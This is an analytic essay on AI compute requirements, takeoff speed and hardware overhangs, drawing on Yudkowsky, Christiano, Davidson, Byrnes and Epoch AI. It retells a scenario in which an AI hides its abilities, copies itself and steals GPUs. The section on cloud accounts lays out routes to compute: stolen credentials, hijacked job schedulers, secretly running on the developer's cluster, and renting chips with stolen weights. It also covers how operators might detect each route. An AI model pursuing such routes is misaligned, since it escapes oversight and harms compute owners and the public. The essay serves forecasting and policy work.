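Yudkowsky expected people to write a seed AI and the AI to rewrite itself. Deep learning, the method behind current AI systems, works differently. Engineers write a fairly short program that sets up a large neural network and a rule for adjusting it. Computers then apply the rule for weeks or months, changing billions of parameters a little at a time until the network predicts text well or solves test problems. Nobody writes the parameters, although they determine most of what the system does. This is closer to the brute-force search that Worley described as a fallback than to a clever program in a basement.

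Deep learning therefore uses computing power both to find the program (training) and to run it afterwards (inference). The brain estimates from around 2000 concern only inference.

### Training and inference

Two approximations give how much computation each requires. N is the number of parameters in the network, and D is the number of tokens in its training text.

training ≈ 6 × N × D FLOP

inference ≈ 2 × N FLOP per token

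To process one token, the computer multiplies each parameter by a signal and adds the result to a running total, which takes two FLOP per parameter. In training, it also works backwards through the network to find how much each parameter contributed to the error. This takes about twice as much arithmetic as the first step, or four FLOP per parameter, so the total is about six. Some models use only part of the network for each token, and for them N counts only the parameters in use.

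Suppose a model has 400 billion parameters and is trained on 15 trillion tokens. Training it takes 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP, and generating one token with the finished model takes 8 × 10^11 FLOP. Epoch AI estimates that training Claude 3.7 Sonnet took a similar amount, 3.4 × 10^25 FLOP, with a range from 1.1 × 10^25 to 10^26.

A hundred PCs from 2001, performing a combined 10^11 operations per second, had far too little memory to run this model. With enough memory, they could have produced a token about every eight seconds, or 750 words in a little over two hours. Training the model on them would have taken 11 million years.

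### What a large run costs

Grok 4 had the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP according to Epoch AI. Training compute for frontier language models has grown about fivefold each year since 2020, so there may well have been a larger run by now. Outsiders have to estimate most of these figures. Epoch AI puts Claude Opus 4 at 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP, for example, but labels the estimate speculative.

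An H100 can do about 10^15 FLOP per second, and training might achieve 40 percent of that. At this rate, training Grok 4 would occupy about 145,000 H100s for 100 days.

The most expensive training run through July 2026 cost hundreds of millions of dollars, according to Poleg's chart *The price of the frontier*. That is about ten times the cost of training GPT-4. Yudkowsky's 1999 plan set aside a "couple of million bucks" for renting a supercomputer. That would be about $3.7 million in the 2023 dollars that Poleg uses, so the most expensive run cost at least fifty times as much. Even Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a much smaller run, cost a few tens of millions of dollars, according to comments from Anthropic that Epoch AI cites.

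Computation grew far more than the price. Yudkowsky's budget would have bought roughly 2.6 × 10^19 operations over three days, and training Grok 4 took nineteen million times as many. Most of the difference came from cheaper computing, which everyone on the lists expected, though they mostly did not expect a method that would use all of it.

Poleg's costs also include only part of the hardware's price, in proportion to how long the run used it, but somebody has to buy the whole cluster first. At roughly $30,000 each, 145,000 H100s cost more than $4 billion, excluding the building and power supply.

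The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026) reports that the world's AI chips together match the computing power of 15 million H100 chips. They need more than 10 gigawatts of electricity, about twice what New York City consumes.

Single data centres have also become very large. Lee (2025), in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, estimated that one site could complete more than 20 such runs a month, and expected xAI's Colossus 2 to more than double that figure by the end of 2026. In September 2026 Epoch AI ranked Colossus 2 as the largest operating AI data centre, at about 946 megawatts. Lee expected Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin to manage more than 225 GPT-4-sized runs a month by the end of 2027. At about 2 × 10^25 FLOP per run, that monthly compute would be enough to train Grok 4 nine times.

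Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta are still increasing their capital spending. They planned to spend about $725 billion in 2026, 77 percent more than in the previous year, according to Tom's Hardware. Much of this pays for data centres and the chips inside them.

### A small program and a large search

P1, the premise that a seed AI needs little computing power, did not distinguish between finding a program and running it. The distinction did not matter when programmers were expected to find the program by thinking. If computers have to find it, P1 can be nearly true about running the finished program but wrong by a factor of trillions about the search for it. In the example, training takes 45 trillion times as much computation as writing one token.

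None of this proves that people could not write a small, capable program by hand, and somebody may still do so. But the programs that can now do a programmer's work came from training runs that no machine of 2001 could have finished. ASCI White would have needed more than two million years to train Grok 4.

P2 holds up less well. It is the claim that software is the missing part, so spare hardware will exist when the software arrives. In deep learning, though, a new capability tends to appear when somebody can afford a large enough training run, so its hardware has only just become affordable too. If someone had posted a complete recipe for Grok 4 to the Extropians list in May 2001, with the training text attached, the list's members would have had the missing ideas but could not have used them for about two decades.

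AI companies now spend much of their computing power on experiments to find out which training recipes work, Transformer reports. Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, said on a podcast that a company wants to be sure it has the right algorithm before it commits to a long and expensive training run. If researchers need chips to discover better software, they keep chips busy even while software progress is slow. Sandberg's late, sharp singularity depended on chips sitting idle during that time.

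Developers also buy hardware about as fast as they can use it, so a new capability finds few idle machines when it appears.

### Christiano's gradual takeoff

Paul Christiano, then a researcher at OpenAI, argued in his 2018 post *Takeoff Speeds* that AI would transform the world before anyone built a superintelligence. Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021) quote much of the post, along with Yudkowsky's replies. Christiano reasoned that a slightly worse AI will probably come before an incredibly intelligent one, and that it would already bring almost as much economic growth and military power. Growth should therefore speed up before superintelligence arrives, which is why he defined a slow takeoff as one in which the world economy doubles over four years before it doubles in one.

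The cost of training supports the first step. If the computation used in the largest runs grows about fivefold a year, then a year before any given system, somebody probably trained one with a fifth of the computation. Other developers are usually not far behind. Grok-3, released in February 2025, was the first model that Epoch AI estimated at over 10^26 FLOP, and on current trends there would be about 30 such models by the start of 2027. A secret basement project could go from nothing to superintelligence without anyone seeing the stages in between. That is much harder for a company that has to pay for each stage and usually sells it to help pay for the next.

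Yudkowsky agreed that a slightly worse AI would come first but argued that it would have much less effect. He pointed out that an hour before the first nuclear reactor became critical, it was almost critical but produced no useful power. The Wright brothers' earlier prototypes were not aeroplanes that flew 80 percent more slowly. An AI that can hide 95 percent of what it is doing from its operators would behave very differently from one that can hide everything, because the first expects to get caught.

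Christiano and Yudkowsky disagreed about chimpanzees for the same reason. Chimpanzees share most of their brain design with humans but have far less effect on the world. Christiano argued that evolution did not select chimpanzees for usefulness, whereas AI developers are trying to make AI useful, so its usefulness should rise more steadily. Yudkowsky thought this explained only why AI might be different. He argued that human ancestors gained a great many abilities through few genetic changes, so a small change to some designs must be able to produce a much more general mind. Developers might reach such a design before weaker AI has had time to spread through the economy.

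So far, Christiano has been more right about the run-up. Weaker AI systems have been useful enough for companies to spend hundreds of billions of dollars a year on hardware for them. This is weaker evidence about the end of the process. World output normally grows by about 3 percent a year, which doubles it in about 23 years, and the four-year doubling has not happened. Yudkowsky had expected output to stay on trend until the world "ends abruptly", so the lack of a boom is not evidence against his view.

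Yudkowsky also described how it might end, stressing that this was only one possibility. A company's AI improves its successor, and the excited staff give it ten times the GPU time. The resulting AI understands that it needs to hide its abilities and builds a concealed version of itself elsewhere on the internet, which "steals GPUs" and experiments until it reaches superintelligence. The scenario still includes the seizure of computers, as in 2001, but with GPUs in place of poorly defended PCs.

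### Davidson's calculation

Davidson (2023), in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, turned the gradual view into a calculation for Open Philanthropy. He estimated the time from AI that could readily automate 20 percent of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, to AI that could automate all of them. He treats all progress as growth in one quantity:

effective compute = software × FLOP per dollar × dollars spent on the run

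"Software" here means the efficiency of the algorithms. If it doubles, each FLOP counts as two.

Davidson's best guess was that full automation needs a training run with 10,000 times as much effective compute as 20 percent automation, but he considered anything from ten times to a hundred million times plausible. GPT-3's training run was about 300 times as large as GPT-2's, and he guessed that two more improvements of that size might be enough, a factor of 90,000. Brain sizes suggest a smaller gap. A brain 10 percent larger seems to add about 5 IQ points, so a brain ten times larger would add 120, "extrapolating heroically". A model ten times larger might need a hundred times as much training compute. His best guess lies between these two estimates, neither of which is strong evidence.

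Davidson then estimated how fast developers would cross this gap. With human investment alone, effective compute would grow about threefold a year on average, so a 10,000-fold increase would take eight years. A fuller model with more bottlenecks gave twelve years. Partial automation speeds up research and economic growth, and including it reduced the twelve years to about five. When he varied the inputs over 10,000 simulations, the median was about three years, and 80 percent of the results fell between 0.8 and 12.5 years.

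The simulated takeoffs of less than a year came mostly from a kind of hardware overhang. If the largest training run uses only a small fraction of the world's chips, a developer can quickly expand the next run by using more chips, without waiting for factories to make them, so a small gap can close almost at once. Davidson thought developers had room to raise that fraction by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000 in 2023, and would have room to raise it by a factor of only 10 to 100 by 2030.

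Much of that room may already be used up. Epoch AI estimates that chips equivalent to about 16 million H100s were operating at the end of 2025. If one run could use every AI chip on Earth, it would have about 110 times the 145,000 H100s in the calculation for Grok 4. One company could never get them all, so the practical limit is lower.

Davidson's result reverses Sandberg's expectation that a late singularity would be sharp. In Davidson's model, AI that is harder to develop tends to bring a slower takeoff, because developers have already used up the easy increases in hardware and weaker systems have more time to have an effect. Both hold that surplus hardware would make a takeoff sharper, but they disagree about whether anyone would leave it unused until advanced AI is developed.

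Computing power has grown faster since 2023 than Davidson's simple calculation assumed. He had effective compute, which includes better software, growing about fivefold a year at first and about 2.5-fold a year later. Epoch AI's fivefold trend is for computation alone. Adding his cautious assumption that software efficiency doubles every two and a half years brings total growth to about 6.6-fold a year. At that rate, developers would cross a 10,000-fold gap in under five years without any help from AI. Planned capital spending has also risen faster than the three-year doubling he expected for spending on computing.

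The same pace may not last that long. Longer training runs account for about a third of the growth in compute since 2018, and Epoch AI says that overall growth could slow after 2027 if runs stop getting longer. Companies could make up for this by using more chips, but those chips would have to come from other uses or new factories.

Davidson's model also leaves out delays in deploying AI and any shortage of data, and it assumes that enough compute would produce AGI even with the algorithms of 2020. A calculation of how fast compute grows is therefore of little use to someone who thinks AGI needs a new idea. Davidson's final estimate kept the median of three years but widened the range to between 0.3 and 20 years.

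### Half a million copies

One large overhang remains even if every chip in the world is in use. Yudkowsky and Soares pointed out that once training ends, the cluster that trained the model is free to run copies of it.

Training a model with N parameters on D tokens takes 6ND FLOP, and generating one token with it takes 2N, so the training compute is enough to generate 3D tokens, whatever the model's size. If D is 15 trillion, that is 45 trillion tokens. If training takes 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds, the same cluster running at the same efficiency could generate 5.2 million tokens per second. At 10 tokens per second per copy, that is about 520,000 copies running at once.

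Ten tokens per second is about 450 words a minute, or three times the speed of ordinary speech. If each copy could do a person's work at that rate, the overhang as defined earlier would be 520,000. The overhang for the whole internet of 2001 was 1,260, using Moravec's estimate of the brain's computing power. The developer would already own or rent all the machines, so it would get the larger surplus without anyone breaking into computers.

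Changing the assumptions behind the calculation mostly lowers the number. Training the example model in 100 days takes about 10,400 H100s, each with 80 gigabytes of memory.

| Change to the calculation | Copies |
|---|---|
| None | 520,000 |
| The training run lasts 200 days | 260,000 |
| Chips are a quarter as efficient at inference as in training | 130,000 |
| Each copy writes 100 tokens per second | 52,000 |
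| Each copy keeps 100,000 tokens of text in memory | At most 16,600 |

The last row matters most for long projects. While a model writes, it stores information about every token it has read, which might take half a megabyte per token in a model of this size. A copy working on a large program, with 100,000 tokens of code and notes in context, would need 50 gigabytes of its own. The cluster would run out of memory long before it ran out of processing power. Newer designs store several times less, so this limit is likely to rise. Chips are also often less efficient at inference, because they spend much of their time fetching parameters from memory.

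Long reasoning reduces how much work each copy gets done. Current models often write thousands of tokens of reasoning before they answer. At 10 tokens per second, 20,000 tokens take 33 minutes. Half a million copies could therefore answer half a million hard questions in about half an hour, but they could not work together to answer one of them in a second.

The 6ND formula, with D as the training text, leaves out reinforcement learning. In this later stage of training, the model writes many attempts at a problem, a checker scores them, and the training procedure makes the successful kinds more likely. If this stage used as much computation as training on the text, a cluster would have to be twice as large to finish both within 100 days, and it could then run twice as many copies. But the cluster would also run many copies of the unfinished model during reinforcement learning, so its owners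 would see much of what the model could do before training ended.

*An illustrative model of backfire risks from pausing AI research* uses the term "training/inference asymmetry" for the number of AI researchers one can run just after training. Half a million copies of a model are half a million researchers only if the model can do research, and even then they need computers for their experiments. A company that uses its whole cluster to run AI researchers has no computers left to test their ideas or train the next model. Bradbury made nearly the same objection to a seed AI in 2001.

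Davidson thought the copies would probably outweigh such limits. His best guess was that AGI, with the algorithms of 2020, would take 10^36 FLOP to train and 10^16 FLOP per second to run, so roughly ten trillion AGIs could run by the time someone had trained one. He expected superintelligence within a year of AGI, because the AGIs would multiply the work going into software by more than ten. AI software was already doubling in efficiency about once a year, so the first doubling after AGI might take a month or less. The slowest part of the loop might then be experiments or months-long training runs, which a seed AI that rewrote its own code would not have had to wait for.

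The surplus is smaller if AGI takes less compute to train. Davidson noted that if training took less than 10^28 FLOP, there might be too few copies of the AGI to speed up research much. The training cluster would then add less to the takeoff, though other machines could make up the difference.

Developers can also use the surplus before AGI exists. Davidson cites an OpenAI result in which generating 100 solutions to a mathematics problem and choosing the best one helped as much as making the model 30 times larger. A developer that cannot yet afford to train an AGI might get similar work by running a weaker model for longer. Davidson estimated that this could reduce the training needed for full automation by a factor of 10 to 1,000, and in his model it brought the date forward by about five years. Takeoff would start sooner, and fewer machines would be available to an AGI when it arrived.

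### From home PCs to cloud accounts

P3 was plausible in 2001 partly because the internet's computing power was spread over more than a hundred million machines, many with careless owners. The hardware that runs large models has far fewer owners. According to Epoch AI, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 percent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent at the beginning of 2024. Epoch AI estimates that Google alone had the equivalent of about 5 million H100s, roughly a quarter of the world total.

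The best-known AI developers own very little AI computing power. OpenAI rents most of its computing power from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, and Anthropic from Amazon and Google, according to Epoch AI. Epoch AI also estimates that these two companies and xAI together probably had less than a quarter of the AI computing power operating at the end of 2025.

Home PCs would be a poor substitute. Suppose an AI took over as many of them as Code Red did, and each had a gaming card with a tenth of the computing power of an H100. The 359,000 machines would equal about 36,000 H100s, a quarter of the cluster in the Grok 4 calculation. This estimate is generous, since most PCs have no such card. The example model's parameters take up 200 gigabytes even at four bits each, which is too much for any single card, so the AI would again have to pass every token between machines in different homes.

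An AI that wanted more computing power would therefore do better to seek cloud capacity. It could use stolen passwords to run programs on a customer's account, take over the software that assigns jobs to chips, or keep running on its developer's own cluster while the developer believed it had stopped. The last would be easier to begin because the AI would already be running on suitable machines, whereas for the other two it would first have to copy its parameters out.

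The AI might also rent computers. At an assumed $2.50 an hour each, 1,000 H100s cost $1.8 million for a month, which is about the budget Yudkowsky hoped for in 1999. On the most favourable assumptions in the table, they could run 50,000 copies of the example model. That budget is far too small to train such a model but large enough to run it, so an AI with stolen parameters and some money would not need to steal computers.

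The concentration of chips in data centres makes a single successful break-in more valuable. One percent of Google's chips is equivalent to 50,000 H100s, enough to run 2.5 million copies on the same assumptions, while an intruder on a home network in 2001 gained one PC. But data centre operators measure how busy their chips are and charge customers for them by the hour, so someone has a financial reason to investigate unexplained use. A cloud company that finds an intruder can also cut off thousands of chips at once, whereas nobody in 2001 could have reached the owners of every infected PC.

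## Whether a little hardware could still be enough

An AI could run on 1,000 rented H100s only because somebody else had already paid to train it. P1 originally meant that a few machines could both find the program and run it, which would require a method that uses far less compute than deep learning. Nobody has demonstrated such a method, but Yudkowsky and a few others still believe one exists.

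### Yudkowsky's case against biological estimates

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra of Open Philanthropy forecast when AGI would arrive from the computing power needed to train a neural network comparable to a brain. Her median date was about 2050. Yudkowsky (2021) rejected the whole approach in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, using an imaginary conversation that begins with Moravec in 1988.

Yudkowsky's main premise is that the computing power an AI needs depends on how much its builders know. Because knowledge is seldom lost, the requirement falls over time while the supply of hardware grows, and AGI becomes possible when the supply meets the requirement. Nobody could plot how the requirement falls, although Moravec and Cotra could plot the supply. A brain's computing power is the amount that evolution's methods required, so it belongs on a different graph. Yudkowsky compared using it to predict AGI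 to noting that a brain runs on 20 watts and waiting for a 20-watt computer.

He also holds that brains are far from the limit of efficiency. He estimated that they spend about half a million times the thermodynamic minimum energy on computing, and he did not expect evolution's software for general intelligence, which is much younger than the neuron, to be any closer to perfect. The energy figure is weaker evidence than it seems, because a cell can waste energy on every signal and still send no more signals than the task requires. *Contra Yudkowsky on Doom from Foom 2* assumes instead that brains are already reasonably efficient for what they do. One commenter there expected better software to improve efficiency by a factor of ten to a thousand before further progress needed new hardware.

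Yudkowsky's last argument is historical. In 2007 the leading entry in the Netflix Prize, a contest to predict how people would rate films, averaged the results of 107 models. Its builders had no standard way to get a better result by putting the same effort into one large model. Anyone who had used that year's methods to estimate how much computing power AGI would need would have based the estimate on the wrong kind of program, and Yudkowsky thought Cotra was making the same mistake with deep learning.

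He would not accept her figure even as a rough upper bound, because the GPT design might not work at that size. He suspected that it would level off at about what he imagined GPT-4 would be like. Her figure could then be too low as well as too high, and the imaginary Open Philanthropy in his dialogue points out that he cannot also call it a predictable overestimate. Yudkowsky conceded that there was "some justice to that". Companies have since gone well beyond GPT-4 with networks of the same family. They added reinforcement learning and other techniques, so nobody has run quite the test he described, but his doubts about the design now look excessive.

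According to Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors*, most of the assumptions in Cotra's report that her contemporaries challenged have held up, but a date in the 2050s no longer seems plausible. Yudkowsky was right that her dates were too late. That lends little support to P1, though, because the progress that made her dates look late came from very large training runs.

Yudkowsky imagines a textbook from the future that explains how to build AI on a home computer from 1995, which had perhaps a tenth of the speed of the PCs Bradbury described. In a conversation quoted in *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* (2023), he said human ingenuity might eventually produce that knowledge, but he did not know whether it would take closer to a hundred years or a thousand. His case therefore supports P1 as a claim about what is possible, but gives little reason to expect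 that the first AGI will be small. He allowed that AI built with a method as inefficient as the present one might end the world before anyone found a better one.

### A brain's method on a gaming computer

Steven Byrnes, who studies the brain to make future AI safe, expects the better method much sooner. *Foom & Doom 1* (Byrnes, 2025) defends the old scenario of a "brain in a box in a basement" against colleagues who think deep learning has refuted it. He expects a small group to build superintelligence with little hardware and almost no warning, probably in 5 to 25 years.

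Byrnes starts his argument from the human cortex, the outer layer of the brain. He regards it as a fairly uniform learning system that begins more or less random, and he points out that the design of the whole brain has to fit in the genome. People with this one design invented farming, science and computers, none of which evolution prepared them for. Byrnes concludes that there is a "simple(ish) core of intelligence" that nobody has yet worked out. He also states his belief, without arguing for it, that language models lack this core and will never reach superintelligence.

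The hardware claim comes from Byrnes's earlier post, *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI*. He took the lower end of Carlsmith's synapse count and argued that copying a brain's method should take much less computation than simulating its cells. For example, a laptop can multiply two numbers far faster directly than by simulating every transistor in a pocket calculator that is multiplying them. He set 10^14 FLOP per second as a conservative upper bound. Nvidia's RTX 4090, a high-end gaming card of 2023, performs 8.3 × 10^13, and he gave a 75 percent chance that one PC with such a card could run a human-level mind at human speed.

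Memory may be the weaker part of this estimate. Byrnes first thought an adult brain stores no more than about 10 gigabytes, which would fit on the card. A reader then reminded him of people with extraordinary memories, such as Kim Peek, who was said to know thousands of books nearly by heart. Byrnes raised the limit to 100 gigabytes, about four times what the card holds, but stood by his odds. The AI researcher Jacob Cannell had told him that training an AGI would take more like a thousand cards, because of memory rather than speed.

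Byrnes thinks the same small machine could also train the AI. He notes that raising a baby to be a twenty-year-old engineer takes only about 20 times as much computation as the engineer's next year of work, whereas for language models the ratio may be several hundred million. At 10^14 FLOP per second, twenty years of training would take about 6 × 10^22 FLOP, roughly 1/8,000 of the computation used in the largest known training run.

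However, a card only just fast enough to run one mind at human speed would need more than twenty years to give it a twenty-year education. Byrnes expects training to take many months on a single card, or a couple of weeks on ten or more H100s. The AI would therefore have to learn with perhaps a twentieth of the computation a person uses, if the brain computes at his upper bound. It might manage this, since children spend much of their time asleep or learning things an engineer doesn't need, and the brain's true figure could be well below his bound. But this is a further assumption that the comparison with the brain doesn't establish.

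If Byrnes is right, deep learning has created the largest hardware overhang so far. Epoch AI counts 16 million H100 equivalents, which at full speed could run about 160 million minds that each need 10^14 FLOP per second. Companies bought those chips for language models and keep them busy, but a different method that needs only a single gaming card would make nearly all of them surplus. P2 would be true again, with software as the missing part. Byrnes also expects the AI to take some of the hardware. He compares the first AI to steal chips to the first zombie in a film, because each theft would make it better at stealing more.

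His argument also doesn't depend on the AI improving itself. He guesses that getting to superintelligence from a method that looks irrelevant will take between zero and 30 person-years of research, and at most about two calendar years. By his account, *AI 2027*, a well-known scenario based on language models, allows millions of person-years for the same step. He thinks most of the difficulty is in getting the method to do anything impressive at all.

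### Whether a large cluster would get there first

Ryan Greenblatt, a safety researcher at Redwood Research, replied that people will have a worse version of the method before they have a good one. If the first working version needs a thousand times as much computing power as a brain, companies with data centres could run it at once, while somebody with a gaming PC would have to wait for improvements. He therefore expects that more than a year before anyone can train a superintelligence on a gaming card, someone will use a much bigger cluster to train a system that automates large parts of AI research. Developers could also combine an early version of the new method with language models, which would make the change more gradual.

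Byrnes answered this in 2023 by arguing that researchers run far more experiments on small machines than on large ones, so a university group or start-up might find the method and bring it to human level with the hardware it already had. This seems plausible for the discovery but less convincing for the months afterwards, because anyone with a promising result could rent ten or a hundred times as many chips, and the owners of the data centres would want to copy the method.

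They also disagree about how wide the human range is. Byrnes's example is AlphaZero, DeepMind's program that learned chess and Go by playing against itself. He says the method was hard to get to the level of a skilled human but then needed little more work to become superhuman. Greenblatt estimates from the Go results that going from skilled human to superhuman takes roughly 30 to 300 times as much computation as reaching the skilled human level. A company can supply that from the chips it already has, but the owner of a single gaming PC can't.

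The other dispute is over whether an undiscovered method exists. In the discussion of *Foom & Doom 1*, one commenter pointed out that several rival network designs have matched the Transformer, the design behind current language models, without substantially beating it. He took this as a sign that they share a bottleneck and that most gains come from scale. Another replied that the whole approach might share that bottleneck, in which case a brain could still work differently. A third noted that about 3 × 10^23 FLOP, perhaps a human lifetime's worth, now costs around $200,000 and might cost $30,000 in five years. Small groups have therefore only recently been able to afford experiments on this scale, so their failure to find a brain-like method is not yet strong evidence that none exists.

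### How fast existing methods get cheaper

P1 could also become true without any new kind of AI, if improvements to deep learning keep reducing the computation it needs. Researchers call this a gain in algorithmic efficiency. They measure it by comparing how much computation the best methods from different years needed to reach the same level of performance. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* uses the term "software progress" instead, because the saving can come from better data as well as better algorithms.

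In *Algorithmic progress in language models*, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) collected more than 200 results on two standard text datasets from 2012 to 2023. They fitted equations to separate the effect of better methods from that of larger models and more training. They estimated that the computation needed for a given performance halved about every eight months, a gain of nearly threefold a year. Their 95 percent interval for the halving time is 5 to 14 months, and another version of the paper gives a 90 percent interval of 2 to 22 months. They measured performance by how well a model predicts text, which, as one of them said in an article from MIT's computer science laboratory, CSAIL, does not cover progress on tasks such as coding and mathematics.

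In December 2025 Epoch AI put the rate at about sixfold a year, with wide uncertainty. The highest estimate comes from MIRI, the institute that Yudkowsky co-founded. Its *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) covers models from 2023 to 2025, includes the training that follows pretraining, and gives a range of 16- to 60-fold a year. "Catch-up" means that it measures the fall in the compute later developers need to reach a level that somebody has already reached.

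At the other extreme, Byrnes estimates in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) that, apart from the Transformer and the right settings for it, changes to the core learning method since 2018 have improved efficiency less than tenfold, or about 30 percent a year. He counts better data, longer inputs and better use of particular chips separately. In 2025, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, had guessed about fourfold a year. Byrnes suspects that this figure includes some gains twice, for instance when engineers restore the efficiency a cluster lost as it grew. He admits that he has never trained a language model, and Amodei has access to results that outsiders don't.

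The table shows how long each rate would take to shrink a training run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP, the estimate for Grok 4, until one machine could finish it in 100 days. If the machines run at 40 percent of their rated speed, the run has to shrink by a factor of about 18,000 for a server with eight H100s and about 1.7 million for a PC with an RTX 4090.

| Estimate | Gain per year | Eight-H100 server | Gaming PC |
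|---|---|---|---|
| Byrnes, core methods only | 1.3-fold | 37 years | 55 years |
| Ho and colleagues | 3-fold | 9 years | 13 years |
| Epoch AI | 6-fold | 5.5 years | 8 years |
| MIRI, low | 16-fold | 3.5 years | 5 years |
| MIRI, high | 60-fold | 2.4 years | 3.5 years |

Cheaper chips would shorten these times a little. Even without them, the wait for the gaming PC could be anywhere from three and a half to 38 years, based on the wider interval from Ho and colleagues.

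### Why the table is a poor forecast

The largest gains from better algorithms may depend on large machines. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach and colleagues (2025) tested individual improvements at different scales. They attribute 72 percent of the gain, measured on a logarithmic scale at 2023 levels of computation, to the switch to Transformers from LSTMs, an older kind of network that reads text one piece at a time. Most of the rest came from a 2022 correction to how developers divided computation between a larger model and more text. Both changes help more in larger training runs. At 10^16 FLOP, all the improvements together may have reduced the computation needed by only a factor of 20, which is less than the improvement in hardware.

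Byrnes gives an example of how this can mislead. Suppose a Transformer's efficiency advantage over an LSTM is ten times larger at the scale of 2025 than at the scale of 2018. A researcher who compares the two years will record a tenfold gain in efficiency, even if nobody changed the algorithm and the gain came from buying more chips. MIT FutureTech's *On the Origins of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, a summary of the same work, reports that most of the innovations tested help equally at every scale and together save less than a factor of ten, so a group working on one machine can count on those. In 100 days a gaming PC supplies about 3 × 10^20 FLOP. That is far more than the small experiments used but far less than the runs where the Transformer's advantage is largest, so the group would get only part of the gains that depend on scale.

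Catch-up rates have a different weakness, since they depend on how wasteful the first model was. In the LessWrong discussion of *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, one reader objected that two models, Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3, accounted for most of the result, and that their developers were widely believed to have used a lot of computation to make up for inefficient methods. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* reports that the final training run for Llama 3.1-405B took 30.84 million GPU hours, while DeepSeek-V3 took 2.788 million on weaker chips. DeepSeek-V3 was released about five months later, and an elevenfold saving in that time works out at more than 300-fold a year, which is too high a rate to extrapolate.

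Part of the fall in running costs also depends on large models. Developers often train a small model on text that a large one has written, a technique called distillation, and Byrnes thinks this is the main reason that running a model of a given quality gets about three times cheaper each year. A basement group could use distillation to match an earlier frontier model on a small machine, but only after a data centre had produced the large model, so the group would still depend on the hardware that P1 was supposed to make unnecessary.

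Yudkowsky had another reason to doubt that a single yearly rate means much. If the computing power needed for a task halved steadily every two or three years, the methods of 2006 could have matched the deep learning of 2021 with about fifty times the computing power. He did not believe this, because he thought the old methods would have failed at some tasks on any machine. His objection is a reason to think the table could be wrong in either direction. A new method could reduce the computing needed by an amount that no trend predicts, and until one appears the gains may be smaller than the trend suggests.

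### Research on a fixed set of chips

If AI systems did the research themselves, the yearly rates could rise sharply even with no new hardware. Forethought's two analyses of a software intelligence explosion depend mainly on r, the number of times AI software efficiency doubles when the total research effort so far doubles. Progress speeds up if r is above 1 and slows down if it is below 1. Forethought's central estimate was about 1.2, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6.

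Those values lead to very different outcomes. Suppose the first doubling takes a month, and the speed of research rises in proportion to software efficiency. With r at 1.2, each doubling needs about 1.8 times as much work as the one before but takes 11 percent less time. The AI would take about eight months to complete the 21 doublings that separate Grok 4's run from a gaming PC. With r at 0.4, the fifth doubling alone would take more than five years. Such an explosion might therefore make P1 true, but only after AI researchers in a data centre had started it.

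This calculation assumes that researchers don't need more chips for their experiments. Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tested the assumption in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), using data from four AI companies. They estimated the elasticity of substitution between research labour and computing power, which measures how easily one can replace the other. If it is above 1, extra labour can keep speeding up research on the same chips, but if it is below 1, the supply of chips eventually limits how fast research can go.

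Their basic model gave an elasticity of about 2.6, but the estimate fell to about zero when they assumed that useful experiments have to grow along with the largest models. If labour and computing power matter equally at the start, a thousand times as much labour would speed up research about 330-fold with an elasticity of 2.6 and hardly at all with one near zero. With an elasticity of 0.5, it would at most double the speed of research.

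The evidence that many gains appear only at large scale bears on which model is right. A million AI researchers with no large cluster to spare will tend to discard an idea that looks useless in a small experiment. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, however, says that scale dependence could be used to argue for or against an explosion, depending on the rest of the model. It also treats scale dependence as weak evidence that past rates are a bad guide to future ones.

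Byrnes's scenario mostly avoids the problem, because if a method can train on a few chips, experiments with it also need little hardware. He counts the slow progress of language models as evidence for his view. If thousands of researchers have improved on the Transformer's efficiency by less than a factor of ten, people get close to a method's limit soon after they find it, and a new method would not need decades of refinement. By the same reasoning, existing deep learning methods are unlikely to improve enough to work with only the hardware that fits in a basement, so his version of P1 depends entirely on someone discovering a new method.

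### Small machines and the frontier

So far, no system trained on a little hardware has matched the best models of its own time. DeepSeek-V3 is the usual example of what a company can do with limited chips, but its final training run would have taken 40 years on eight of those chips. The most striking result on a single server is the researcher Andrej Karpathy's nanochat, which matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests after three hours of training on eight H100s. That training cost $73, compared with about $43,000 for the original GPT-2.

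GPT-2 was seven years old by then. Byrnes splits the 600-fold saving into a factor of about 6 from cheaper hardware, 8 from better data, 5 from better learning methods and 2.5 from better use of the chips. Without the cheaper hardware, the saving is a factor of 100 in seven years, or slightly less than a doubling each year. At that rate a single server would need about 15 years to catch up with Grok 4, and the leading models would have improved further by then.

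Chess is a better precedent for P1. Byrnes quotes Christiano's remark that a brain much smaller than an insect's is enough to play far better than any human, although people once thought the game drew on all their intelligence. Science and programming might also need less computing power than they seem to. But DeepMind used thousands of specialised chips to train AlphaZero, so chess is stronger evidence that a little hardware could run such a program than that it could find one.

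All of this is consistent with Byrnes's prediction that the new method will look unimpressive until shortly before it overtakes everything else. That delay also makes his prediction hard to test in advance. He concedes that technologies with great commercial value rarely make sudden leaps that somebody could have made years earlier, but he gives exceptions, including wheels on suitcases, Bitcoin and, arguably, the nuclear chain reaction.

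### A limit of eight chips

People who think a little hardware might be enough for dangerous AI want much stricter rules than those who worry only about giant data centres. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Yudkowsky and Soares propose that nobody be allowed to own more than eight of the most advanced GPUs of 2024 without international monitoring. They would set the limit this low because nobody knows where the danger begins. They would also ban publishing research on more efficient AI methods.

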